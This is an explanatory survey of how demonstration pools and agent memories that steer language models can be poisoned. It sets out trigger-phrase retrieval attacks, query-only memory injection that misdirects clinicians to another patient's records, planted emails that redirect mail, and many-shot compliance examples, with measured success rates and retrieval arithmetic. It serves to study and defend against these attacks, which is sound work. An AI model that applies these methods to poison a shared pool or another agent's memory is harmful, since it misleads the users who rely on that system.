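# Poisoning and Governance of Example Pools Used to Steer Language Models at Inference Time

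## What a demonstration pool is and how it steers a model

A demonstration pool is a stored collection of worked examples, or demonstrations, each of which usually pairs a request with a response. When a user sends a request to a language model, software picks a few examples from the pool and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model tends to answer the new request in the manner of those examples. Developers use pools to set the format and tone of answers, and researchers have used them to bring answers closer to the values of a particular country or political group. The examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone who can get an entry into the pool can therefore influence the model's behaviour without access to the model itself.

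### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Albert Einstein was German; Isaac Newton was English; Thomas Edison was", which a model such as GPT-4 continues with "American". The two completed statements convey the task without any instruction that mentions nationality. If they had described Einstein as a physicist and Newton as a mathematician, the same model would probably have continued "Thomas Edison was" with "an inventor".

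Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the method at scale on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They gave it as many demonstrations as its prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unfinished case to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, updates the weights through further training and typically needs at least thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or only recognises one from its training. The demonstrations select the behaviour in both cases, so this question matters less for poisoning.

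The technique began with earlier models, but Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current Claude models, still describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of output.

### One cycle through a pool

Suppose the operator of an advice assistant keeps 1,000 question-and-answer pairs contributed by the public, and the software shows the model five of them with every query. One contributor submits a pair whose question is whether to lend a sister money for her rent. The answer recommends first agreeing on a repayment date in writing. The operator stores the pair as one entry.

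An embedding model then converts the entry's question into a vector. This is a separate program whose output is a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Weeks later a user asks how to handle a brother who needs a loan. The same program converts this query too, and the software compares its vector *u* with the vector *v* of each stored question. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

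$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which for a good embedding model means that the two questions are about nearly the same thing. The questions about the brother's loan and the sister's rent share few words, but their vectors should be close together. The software ranks all 1,000 entries by this value, takes the top five, and builds a prompt from a short instruction, the five pairs and the user's question. The model continues that text with an answer, which may well suggest putting the terms in writing.

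In this set-up, the ranking uses only the question in each entry, so the answer does not affect whether the entry reaches a prompt. The model imitates the answer, however, and a contributor can write a question that many users will ask and attach any answer to it.

Similarity retrieval also concentrates an entry's influence on prompts that resemble it. If the software drew its five examples at random, each entry would appear in about five of every 1,000 prompts, whatever their subject. Under similarity retrieval, the entry on the sister's rent could appear in most prompts about lending to relatives, making up a fifth of the demonstrations in each, and in none about houseplants.

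Five examples is a realistic number. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) retrieved the five most similar human-annotated scenarios for each new one, to steer a model's choices towards a given profile of moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. The five also had to include every possible score for the value in question, to show the model the whole scale. Many systems adjust similarity ranking in some such way, and each adjustment changes what an entry must have to be picked.

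### Fixed sets, open banks and agent memories

The simplest pool is a fixed set of examples that the developer writes and includes in every prompt. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in-context defense, which uses such a set as a safety measure. It puts several harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, before the user's query so that the model declines unsafe requests in the same way. To poison such a set, an attacker would need the developer's access to the prompt.

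An open bank takes entries from people outside the development team. A University of Washington project proposed an early version called "case repositories". Communities would democratically judge scenarios involving an AI system, and the collected cases would play a role like that of case law, which supplements statutes. In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a working bank to steer models towards the values of four groups of Americans, divided by party and by whether they took part in religious activities. It held 360 scenarios, each with a prompt from an existing set of conversations, responses of five types, and people's ratings of how appropriate each response was. The researchers recruited 544 raters through a crowd-work platform, so the bank was open only in a limited sense.

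Chen and colleagues selected scenarios for the prompt using a weighted sum of similarity and two other scores, which they computed for each scenario and each group. *Stability* is high when members of the group give a response similar ratings, and *contrast* is high when individual members rate the different responses very differently. In the version that worked best, the prompt showed the model a response that the group rated highly beside one that it rated poorly.

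The raters wrote none of this text, but their ratings helped determine which scenarios the model saw and which response counted as the good one. A contributor is therefore any person, account or program whose input, even if only a rating, can become part of an entry. The design guaranteed two ratings per group for each scenario, so one dishonest rater could have supplied half of a group's ratings for a scenario.

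This kind of steering works, though unevenly. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, put survey questions with a country's answers into the prompt of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and asked it to predict that country's most common answers to other questions. Across 13 countries it got about 71% right, roughly eight points better than when the prompt only described the country. Answers that the model had inferred for each country without human data, chosen to be consistent with one another, worked about as well overall. Their gains over a bare description were large for Turkey and Jordan but insignificant for Nigeria and Russia. Adding real answers to four questions, picked where the model was least certain, raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than thirty points.

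Commercial products already turn users' input into demonstrations. LangSmith, a tool for testing applications that run on language models, has a feature for AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, when a person corrects a judge's score, the software saves the correction, with any explanation the person attached, and inserts it into the judge's later prompts. This can take a minute or two. The default is five corrections per prompt, and if the store holds more, the software picks at random. MLflow, a platform for developing machine-learning systems, has a similar feature that stores experts' feedback as specific examples and gives the judge the most relevant ones for each new input. In both products, the contributors are people reviewing a judge's work. The imaginary advice service is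 more open, because its bank of examples serves a public assistant and accepts entries from anyone.

An agent's memory grows without anyone deliberately contributing to it. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks, often with tools and over many steps, and its memory stores past interactions or facts. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which the memory holds pairs of a past task and what the agent did about it. For a new task, the software retrieves the most similar pairs and uses them as demonstrations, and it may then add the new task and its outcome to the memory. EHRAgent, one of the paper's three test systems, writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. Its memory began with 100 entries and grew to 2,411 when the researchers stored every run.

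Companies sell this design too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides agents with an "episodic" memory from which they retrieve relevant past experiences by semantic search. *Memory scaling for AI agents*, from the data company Databricks, describes a memory shared by many users, so that a way of working learned from one user can immediately help another. In one test, an agent that answers business questions from a database scored 2.5% with an empty memory and over 50% after it had taken in 62 records of users' conversations, compared with 33% for instructions written by experts. An AI judge had filtered the records for helpfulness, but nobody had checked them against correct answers. Not all of the gain comes from demonstrations, because the system also extracts general rules from the conversations. An agent memory acts as a demonstration pool only to the extent that it returns past interactions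 as examples.

Besides EHRAgent, Xiong and colleagues tested AgentDriver, which plans a car's path, and an agent that classifies attacks on networked devices.

| Pool | Who or what supplies the entries | Entries | Shown per query | How the software picks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent (Xiong and colleagues) | the agent's own runs | 100 at the start | 4 | similarity |
| AgentDriver (Xiong and colleagues) | the agent's own runs | 180 at the start | 1 | similarity |
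| Network-attack agent (Xiong and colleagues) | the agent's own runs | 100 at the start | 3 | comparison of traffic features |
| Moral-choice scenarios (Adams and colleagues) | paid annotators | 296 | 5 | similarity, with every score represented |
| LangSmith corrections (LangChain) | people who correct an AI judge | grows with use | 5 by default | at random |
| Advice assistant (imaginary) | members of the public | 1,000 | 5 | similarity |

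### Poisoned prompts and poisoned weights

A poisoned example is an entry that someone has written or altered so that the model behaves as an attacker wants when the software retrieves it. He et al. describe their work as the first to study this kind of attack on in-context learning. They assumed an attacker who controlled part of the example set but did not know the model, the later queries or the number of examples in each prompt. Their attacker wanted the model to make more mistakes in general and achieved this by slightly rewording examples while leaving the labels correct. Other attackers want one particular answer. In the advice assistant, a poisoned entry might pair an ordinary question about lending to relatives with a recommendation to go through one named loan company.

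If this pair were in a model's training data instead, training would adjust the weights slightly in response to it, along with the adjustments from everything else. Any effect would then be part of the model for every user and every query, and deleting the pair from the dataset afterwards would not change the weights. In the pool, the same pair acts only when it is in the prompt, so it cannot affect the answer to a user who asks about houseplants. Once the operator deletes it, the software builds the next prompt without it. Si and colleagues count this reversibility among the advantages of steering without training, because a developer can deploy or roll back a change quickly and cheaply, and can log each version.

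The contrast is a little less sharp for agent memories. If an agent copies a bad example and the software stores the result, the copy can mislead later tasks even after the original is gone. Xiong and colleagues observed this with ordinary mistakes and called it error propagation. Databricks has seen agents cite incorrect notebooks from earlier runs and then reuse the results with more confidence. Neither case involved an attacker, but a poisoned entry could spread the same way.

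Replacing the model does not remove poison from the memory either. Databricks presents it as a benefit that a newer model can immediately use everything in the existing memory, but that would include any poison. Poison in the old model's weights would be retired with that model, unless the developer trained the new one on the same data.

### What agent-memory results can say about human-written banks

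Most published measurements of poisoned demonstrations concern agent memories, and few concern banks that people write. The advice assistant uses a bank written by people, so we will repeatedly need to consider which of the agent-memory results apply to it.

The later half of the cycle, retrieval and prompting, carries over best. The software can compare vectors and put the closest matches in the model's prompt in the same way whether the store holds clinicians' past queries or strangers' advice. Xiong and colleagues found in all three of their agents that the closer a new task was to a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. There is no obvious reason why a bank of human advice would be exempt, although the size of the effect could well differ. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model by present standards, and AgentDriver received only one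 demonstration per task, so a bad example had no others to offset it. In the advice assistant, a bad example would usually appear alongside four legitimate ones.

The method of inserting a bad record carries over much less. An attacker who targets an agent memory often has to get the agent itself to produce and save the record, which can fail. A contributor to an open bank only has to type an entry and submit it, but the bank's operator can have someone read each submission before it goes live. That review is harder to arrange for an agent that saves its own runs all day. Success also means different things in the two settings. A test can establish whether code that answers a question about patient records is right. Advice about lending money to a brother can be slanted without containing a false statement, so counting wrong outputs may miss the harm that matters most in a human-written bank.

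## How poisoned examples enter a pool and reach a prompt

A poisoned example changes an answer only if it gets into the pool, the software retrieves it for a query, and the model follows it. In the advice assistant, the pair that recommends one named loan company has no effect if the operator rejects it, if nobody asks about lending to relatives, or if the model instead imitates the four clean examples in the same prompt.

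The chance that a planted entry affects a given answer is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{effect})=P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

An attack that works 80% of the time at each of three steps works only about 51% of the time overall. Researchers report success rates for different steps or combinations of steps, sometimes under the same name, so two rates may not be comparable.

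### Routes into a pool

The simplest route is open submission, as in the advice assistant, where an attacker only has to pass whatever check the operator applies before an entry goes live.

An attacker with direct write access skips even that check. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes such an attacker, on the grounds that some agents use a memory hosted by another company or draw on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attack also requires the user's query to contain a trigger, which is a short phrase. The researchers searched for phrases that would give any query containing them a vector far from those of normal questions, and put the same phrase in the poisoned entries. As a result, almost all the entries near a query with the trigger are poisoned.

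Researchers planted 20 poisoned entries among about 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, four among 10,000 encyclopedia passages used by a question-answering agent, and two among about 700 records in EHRAgent, which answers clinicians' questions about patients. On average, every retrieved item was poisoned for 81% of the queries with a trigger, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, for 63%. Accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. The attack requires someone to get the trigger into the victim's query, and a person asking the advice assistant about a brother's loan is unlikely to type an odd phrase by chance.

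If an agent saves its own interactions, an attacker can poison its memory just by using the agent and phrasing requests so that it produces and saves a bad record.

Untrusted tool output is a more indirect route, because the attacker does not need to use the agent. The agent reads an email, a web page or a file while working, and some of the text ends up in its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways this can happen. The text may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. It may resemble information that the agent has standing instructions to keep. It may survive when the agent summarizes a long session, or it may become a step in a procedure that the agent saves after finishing a task.

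Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this route with emails and calendar invitations. In one message, the attacker claimed that a colleague's address had changed. If the agent stored the claim, it could later send the user's mail for that colleague to the attacker. They ran 16 such scenarios with four models and five memory designs, each design already loaded with a simulated working week. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time on average.

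ExpeL, the design most like a demonstration pool, keeps records of past attempts at tasks and uses them as examples. It had the lowest rates of acting on the poison in these tests, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues suggest that it treated its memories as earlier examples rather than established facts. This is some reason to expect lower rates from poisoned demonstrations than from poisoned facts. But most of the planted messages made factual claims, which suit a store of facts better than a store of examples, and ExpeL was very vulnerable to attacks written in a more commanding style.

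An attacker may be able to poison a pool without writing a false entry, by influencing which authentic entries are kept. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed set of authentic, successful experiences and changed only which of them the agent kept. Depending on the model, this produced the unwanted behaviour on 52% to 84% of the multiple-choice queries that the agent had answered properly both without any memory and with a fair selection. The researchers imposed the selection themselves, so the result does not show how easily an outsider could do so. In a human-written bank, however, people who rate entries or vote on which ones to keep have this kind of influence. For example, someone could slant the advice on family loans by voting down every honest pair that recommends saying no.

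### Poisoning a shared memory by using it

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary user's access. It assumes that all users of an agent share one memory. The attacker can send queries and read the answers, but cannot directly edit the memory or change other users' queries.

The attack targets queries that mention one particular thing, such as a patient's identification number, and tries to make the agent answer as though they had mentioned another. A clinician who asks for one patient's prescriptions would get those of a different patient. An honest question about the first patient gives the agent no reason to look up the second, so the attacker adds text that supplies a false reason. The agent then saves the question along with its misdirected reasoning. Over a series of similar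 queries, the attacker gradually removes the added text. The agent keeps producing the misdirected reasoning because it retrieves its own earlier records as demonstrations. By the end, the memory holds records in which an ordinary-looking question leads to the wrong patient, and a later user's question about the same patient will closely resemble them.

The researchers attacked three agents: EHRAgent with two hospital databases, a shopping agent, and a question-answering agent they built. In each set-up they tried nine pairs, each with a victim term and a replacement, and used 10 or 15 attack queries per pair. They shuffled the attack queries among 30 or 50 harmless queries from simulated users.

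On average, 98.2% of the attack queries left a record of the intended kind, and 76.8% of later test queries about the victim term produced the misdirected reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for EHRAgent on the MIMIC-III hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o. Storage almost always succeeded, so most of the variation came from retrieval and from whether the model followed what it retrieved. Performance on unrelated queries changed by less than two points on average, except on the question-answering agent, where it dropped by ten. An operator who watched only general accuracy would probably have missed the attack on the other two agents.

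The conditions favoured the attacker in two ways. First, users shared a memory, so the attacker's records could reach other people. With separate memories, the attacker would have had to take over another account. Second, EHRAgent's memory began with only four records and the other two agents' memories with none, and the harmless queries that the researchers mixed in were unrelated to the victim term. The attacker had therefore supplied practically every stored record about the victim term by the time a test query about it arrived.

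### Stores that already hold legitimate records

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent with and without legitimate records already in its memory. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, four on general health queries and two on the victim patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

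The two models resisted the attack at different stages. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of attack queries that produced a poisoned record fell from 100% to about 27%, so most attempts failed before retrieval. Llama still stored a poisoned record for almost every attack query but stopped giving the wrong patient's data. An operator who inspected the two memories would have found more poisoned records in Llama's, although its answers were safer.

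Six records is a small number to make such a difference, and there are reasons not to rely too heavily on the result. The researchers used a single pair of patients and a single test question, and varied only the wording of the attack, in 50 versions. Each version had two attack queries, compared with 15 per pair in the original tests on EHRAgent. Their agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which penalizes every extra word in a record. The attack records contained some of the attacker's added text, while the two clean records on the same patient were short questions much like the test question. Ranking by vectors might not have separated them as clearly.

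The protection also weakened when the agent retrieved more records. With four attack queries, raising the number of retrieved records from three to ten increased the attack's success rate from about 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% on Llama. The two clean records could fill most of a three-record prompt but only a fifth of a ten-record one.

Dong and colleagues had varied the number of harmless queries themselves, using vector similarity and three pairs per dataset, and their results are mixed. These are the attack success rates:

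| Agent and data | 25 harmless queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Shopping agent | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

The attack lost more than half of its success on MIMIC-III and little or none on the other two. Dong and colleagues think this may be because MIMIC-III questions are short and similar in structure whichever patient they concern. A harmless record about another patient's last admission can therefore closely resemble a question about the victim's, and can take the poisoned record's place in the prompt. On eICU, where the attack swapped one drug for another, and in the shopping tests, the harmless records seem to have been too different from the test queries to compete with the poisoned ones.

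Neither experiment supports a general rule that larger stores are safer. Sunil and colleagues reason that the attack would be very hard against a real hospital system because it holds millions of records. But records protect a query only if the software would retrieve them for it, and a hospital with millions of records may have only two on a patient who arrived yesterday.

### How many planted entries go on to change behaviour

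Two benchmarks from 2026 follow planted text through the later steps. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases against two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The planted instruction reached the memory in 34.25% of cases for OpenClaw and 66.67% for HERMES. They call this the attack success rate, but it corresponds to injection success. In those cases, the instruction affected the agent's behaviour in a later session 17.40% of the time for OpenClaw and 64.70% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates within each type of attack and averaging over the types gives a full-chain success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

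Much of this gap comes from how the two systems are designed. HERMES saves more freely and copies its saved memory into the prompt at the start of each session, so a stored entry doesn't have to rank highly in a search to be included. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

One of the six attack types is close to a poisoned demonstration. The attacker plants a made-up account of a past task, describing the approach taken and its successful outcome, in the format the agent uses for its own experiences. OpenClaw stored 31.67% of these accounts and acted on 11.72% of those it stored, while HERMES stored 73.33% and acted on 35.45% of those. OpenClaw therefore acted on roughly 4% of all the planted accounts, and HERMES on roughly 26%. For HERMES, this type was the least likely of the six to change behaviour once stored, which fits the low figures for ExpeL. But these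 numbers come from one model, and the researchers left out memories shared between users.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one piece of malicious text to one tool result in an agent's first task. The agent then worked through a sequence of ordinary tasks without further interference, saving and retrieving memories as it went. They compared five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives their results for tasks within a single domain, such as banking or travel, before any tuning of the malicious text.

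| Memory system | Poison stored | Poison retrieved (share of later tasks) | Followed when retrieved | Followed (share of later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, and the model followed it in about a quarter of the tasks where they retrieved it. The difference between 21% for A-MEM and 8% for Graphiti therefore comes almost entirely from retrieval. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session but returns short facts extracted from it. In one run the researchers inspected, it had stored the poison word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the poison. Mem0 extracts facts before it stores anything, so much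 of the poison was never stored.

An attacker can raise the lower rates by refining the malicious text. Yang and colleagues had another model rewrite it repeatedly and test each version on practice tasks. The share of later tasks in which the text was retrieved from Letta rose only from 65% to 72%, but the agent followed it in 64% of the tasks where it was present, up from 24%.

The same tests confirm that poison can spread within an agent memory, as ordinary mistakes do. Even before the rewriting, about 40% of the poisoned retrievals from A-MEM included at least one entry that had picked up the poison in a later task. A human-written bank doesn't normally store the assistant's answers as new examples, so its poisoned entries should not multiply unless someone submits more.

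In a further test, the researchers filled each memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the tasks began. The poison reached fewer prompts in every system than in the same task sequences without that history. Letta retrieved it in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it. The other four systems remained vulnerable. With Memora, the agent followed the poison in about 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the task sequences contained at least one such task. A low rate per query can still expose many users of a busy system to the poison over time.

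All of these systems except ExpeL, MINJA's targets and the driving agent mix examples with facts, notes or instructions. None of these systems is a bank of human-written advice. Their retrieval results apply to the advice assistant better than their storage rates do. The retrieval results also show that the outcome depends strongly on what else the software could have retrieved.

### The share of a pool and the share of a prompt

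Suppose an attacker gets ten entries on lending to relatives into the advice assistant's pool of 1,000. The poison makes up 1% of the pool. If the software drew five entries at random from the whole pool for each prompt, the chance that a prompt contained at least one poisoned entry would be

$$1-\frac{\binom{990}{5}}{\binom{1000}{5}}\approx 0.05$$

Similarity retrieval narrows the draw to entries close to the query, though. Suppose the pool has 20 honest entries on lending to relatives, and treat all 30 entries on the topic as equally likely to match a given query. The chance becomes

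$$1-\frac{\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{30}{5}}\approx 0.89$$

About 89% of prompts on the topic would contain poison, with an average of 1.7 poisoned examples among the five. The result depends on how many honest entries share the topic:

| Honest entries on the topic | Poisoned share of the topic | Prompts on the topic with at least one poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 89% |
| 50 | 17% | 61% |
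| 100 | 9% | 38% |
| 200 | 5% | 22% |
| 990 (the whole pool) | 1% | 5% |

The poison is 1% of the pool in every row.

Treating the 30 entries as equally likely matches is a simplification, and a real attacker could do better or worse. Ten close paraphrases of the most common question on the topic might take all five places whenever someone asked it, while ten poorly worded entries might never rank above the legitimate ones. The trigger in *AgentPoison* is an extreme case of the more successful attack, since it creates a topic with no legitimate entries. Chen and colleagues found that even one poisoned entry gave an average retrieval success of 62%.

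In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) measured the share of poisoned records both in an agent's memory and among the records retrieved from it. Their attack arrives in a document that the agent reads, which contains code that builds a memory of 110 records. Ten of them present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check on the data, as proven practice. The researchers ran 12 everyday data-analysis queries against this memory and retrieved 48 records in total, of which 23 were poisoned. Poisoned records made up 9% of the memory and 48% of the records retrieved. Retrieval that ignored the content of the records would have returned about four poisoned ones. The researchers wrote both the queries and the poisoned records by hand, and 12 queries is a small test. They did not report how often the agent then took an unsafe shortcut.

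An attack can also fail when the poisoned share is large. In the test that began with six clean records, the two attack queries could have supplied up to a quarter of the store, and the attack almost always failed. In MINJA's main tests on EHRAgent, the poisoned share was similar, about a fifth or more, but the attack succeeded 57% of the time on one database and 90% on the other. The models and retrieval methods differed, so the share of clean records about the victim may not fully explain the difference. Still, nobody could have predicted these results from the poisoned share of the store.

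When a pool is sampled at random, the overall share of poisoned examples can be used to estimate how often they will reach a prompt. LangSmith picks corrections at random when it has more than fit in the prompt, so if 1% of the corrections are poisoned, about 5% of prompts with five corrections will contain one, whatever the subject. If a pool retrieves by similarity, the operator can use the overall share to estimate roughly how many entries to find and remove, but not to put a useful limit on how often users who ask about a particular topic will encounter them.

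A random sample of prompts can miss poison that is concentrated in one topic. If 2% of the advice assistant's queries concern lending to relatives, fewer than 2% of all prompts contain poison, even though 89% of the prompts on that topic do. An operator who read 100 randomly chosen prompts would see no poison about one time in six. Operators can't count poisoned entries they haven't recognised, but they can count how many entries the pool holds on each topic and how often users ask about it. A handful of submissions would have the most effect on a topic that many people ask about and few entries cover.

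## How much a poisoned example changes the model's answers

Even if the software puts the loan-company entry in a prompt with four honest examples about lending to relatives, the model may ignore it, as the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests usually did before the malicious text was refined. Whether the model ignores the entry depends mainly on how it would have answered without examples, what the other examples show, where the poisoned one appears in the prompt, and how the model was trained.

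### Examples as evidence

A common explanation of in-context learning is that the model uses the examples to infer which task it should do, or which persona it should speak as. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express this with Bayes' rule. Let *c* be the persona that the examples suggest and *c′* everything else. After the model has processed the examples *x*, the odds are

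$$\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}\times\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which measure how far the model leaned towards the persona before it had any examples. The second is the strength of the evidence, which measures how much more likely the examples would be if the persona were active. Further examples multiply the odds. The probability of a persona with very low prior odds can stay near zero despite a lot of evidence, and then a few more examples can make that persona dominant.

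Bigelow and colleagues observed this pattern in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 answers that fitted a persona training had made unlikely, such as a person who believes life has no meaning. The probability of an answer in character rose slowly at first, then steeply around 50%, and then levelled off. Each additional example counted for somewhat less than the one before. A formula based on this account predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98.

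An example also provides stronger evidence when it separates the possibilities better. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes small models that had to work out from examples whether the task was addition, subtraction or multiplication. Errors fell quickly with more examples, and faster when each example distinguished better between the operations. The pair 2 and 2 gives 4 under both addition and multiplication, so any number of copies could not distinguish the two. Similarly, an honest entry about saying no to a brother may do little to contradict a recommendation of one loan company, because the entry is not about lenders.

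### The task and the planted pattern together

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, apply the same reasoning to poisoned prompts. Their "dual-learning hypothesis" is that the model learns the honest task and the planted pattern at the same time, and that the answer depends on the balance between them. For a prompt with *m* poisoned and *n* clean examples, their analysis can be written as

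$$\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid S)}{P(\text{task}\mid S)}=\frac{P(\text{pattern})}{P(\text{task})}\times\frac{r^{m}}{q^{n}}$$

Here *S* is the set of examples, *r* is the factor by which each poisoned example raises the odds of the planted pattern, and *q* is the factor by which each clean one lowers them. Ren and colleagues use the inverse of this ratio to derive an upper limit on the attack's success. They assume that the active pattern fully determines the answer, so the formula is better for identifying what matters than for predicting exact rates.

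Suppose, using invented numbers, that each poisoned example in the advice assistant's prompt multiplies the odds of the planted advice by 20 and each honest one divides them by 3. The table shows the probability that the assistant gives the planted advice when the prompt contains five examples. In the first case, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, which might fit advice the model would hardly ever give. In the second, they are 1 to 10, which might fit advice that is only slightly slanted.

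| Poisoned examples out of five | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 60% |
| 3 | 47% | 99% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% |

One poisoned example has almost no effect in either case. The model's answers change as the number of poisoned examples rises from two to four when the planted advice is outlandish, and from one to three when it is slanted. In the earlier calculation, where ten poisoned and 20 honest entries share a topic, most prompts on the topic contained at least one poisoned example, but only 19% contained three or more. With the numbers above, the model would give the planted advice in about 11% of answers on the topic if the advice is outlandish and 41% if it is slanted. Slanted advice is therefore easier to plant, and it is also harder for a reader to spot.

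Ren and colleagues tested their hypothesis by adding clean examples to poisoned prompts. They chose half of these examples for their similarity to the poisoned prompt and half because the model labelled them correctly with high confidence. In one of their attacks, the poisoned examples contained a trigger phrase and the attacker's chosen label, and the attack succeeded when the model gave that label to new texts containing the trigger. On a film-review task, adding the clean examples cut this attack's success rate on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, from 92% to 36%. Randomly chosen clean examples helped less, and adding more than six examples brought little further gain.

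The remedy worked less well on the much larger OPT-66B, where the attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 76% and accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped from 88% to 69%. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the attack succeeded only 6% to 12% of the time even without the remedy, and some of those cases were probably ordinary mistakes. The highest success rates were on older open models.

The advice assistant's honest examples share the poisoned entry's topic, whereas the clean examples in these tests lacked the trigger. According to Ren and colleagues' analysis, clean examples have more influence when they resemble the trigger. Honest entries about borrowing from lenders should therefore counter the loan-company entry better than ones about houseplants, although nobody tested this on a bank of advice.

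### Mixed examples in four models

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, varied the balance between two kinds of example in a prompt. Both kinds show an assistant giving a helpful answer, but the request is harmless in the benign examples and one that a safety-trained model should refuse in the harmful ones. Dai and Patel put 4 to 128 examples in each prompt, followed by one of 1,404 new harmful requests. Another model judged whether the answer was a refusal.

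When the total number of examples was fixed, compliance rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B it stayed low whatever the mix, though the longest prompts showed small but statistically significant differences. The models evidently distinguished harmful examples from the rest, because if the examples had simply taught them to comply with everything, only the total number would have mattered.

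To find out whether benign examples had any effect of their own, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of benign ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of compliance:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(N_h+1)+\beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

*P* is the probability that the model complies, and *N*ₕ and *N*ᵦ are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. Because of the logarithms, going from 3 examples to 7 has the same predicted effect as going from 15 to 31. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that later examples add less. Benign examples dilute the harmful ones if *β*₂ is negative and amplify them if it is positive.

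| Model | Compliance with no examples | *β*₂ | Effect of benign examples | Odds multiplied by, from 0 to 31 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | dilution | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | dilution | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | not significant | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | slight amplification | 1.12 |

The last column is calculated from the fitted formula, using natural logarithms. Even in Gemma, 31 benign examples only halve the odds. An operator could not rely on benign examples to neutralize harmful ones, and in two of the four models the benign examples would not help at all.

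The same mix of examples could move two models in opposite directions. With 48 benign examples followed by 16 harmful ones, Llama's compliance rate was about ten percentage points lower than with no examples, while Gemma complied with 51% of the requests, more than twice its rate without examples. Test results from one model therefore don't reliably predict how another will respond to the same pool.

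Dai and Patel repeated the comparison with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and with harmful requests rewritten to be harmless with much the same sentence structure. The trends were similar. The result depended on whether the assistant in the example had answered an actually harmful request, and the topic and style of the benign examples do not seem to explain it.

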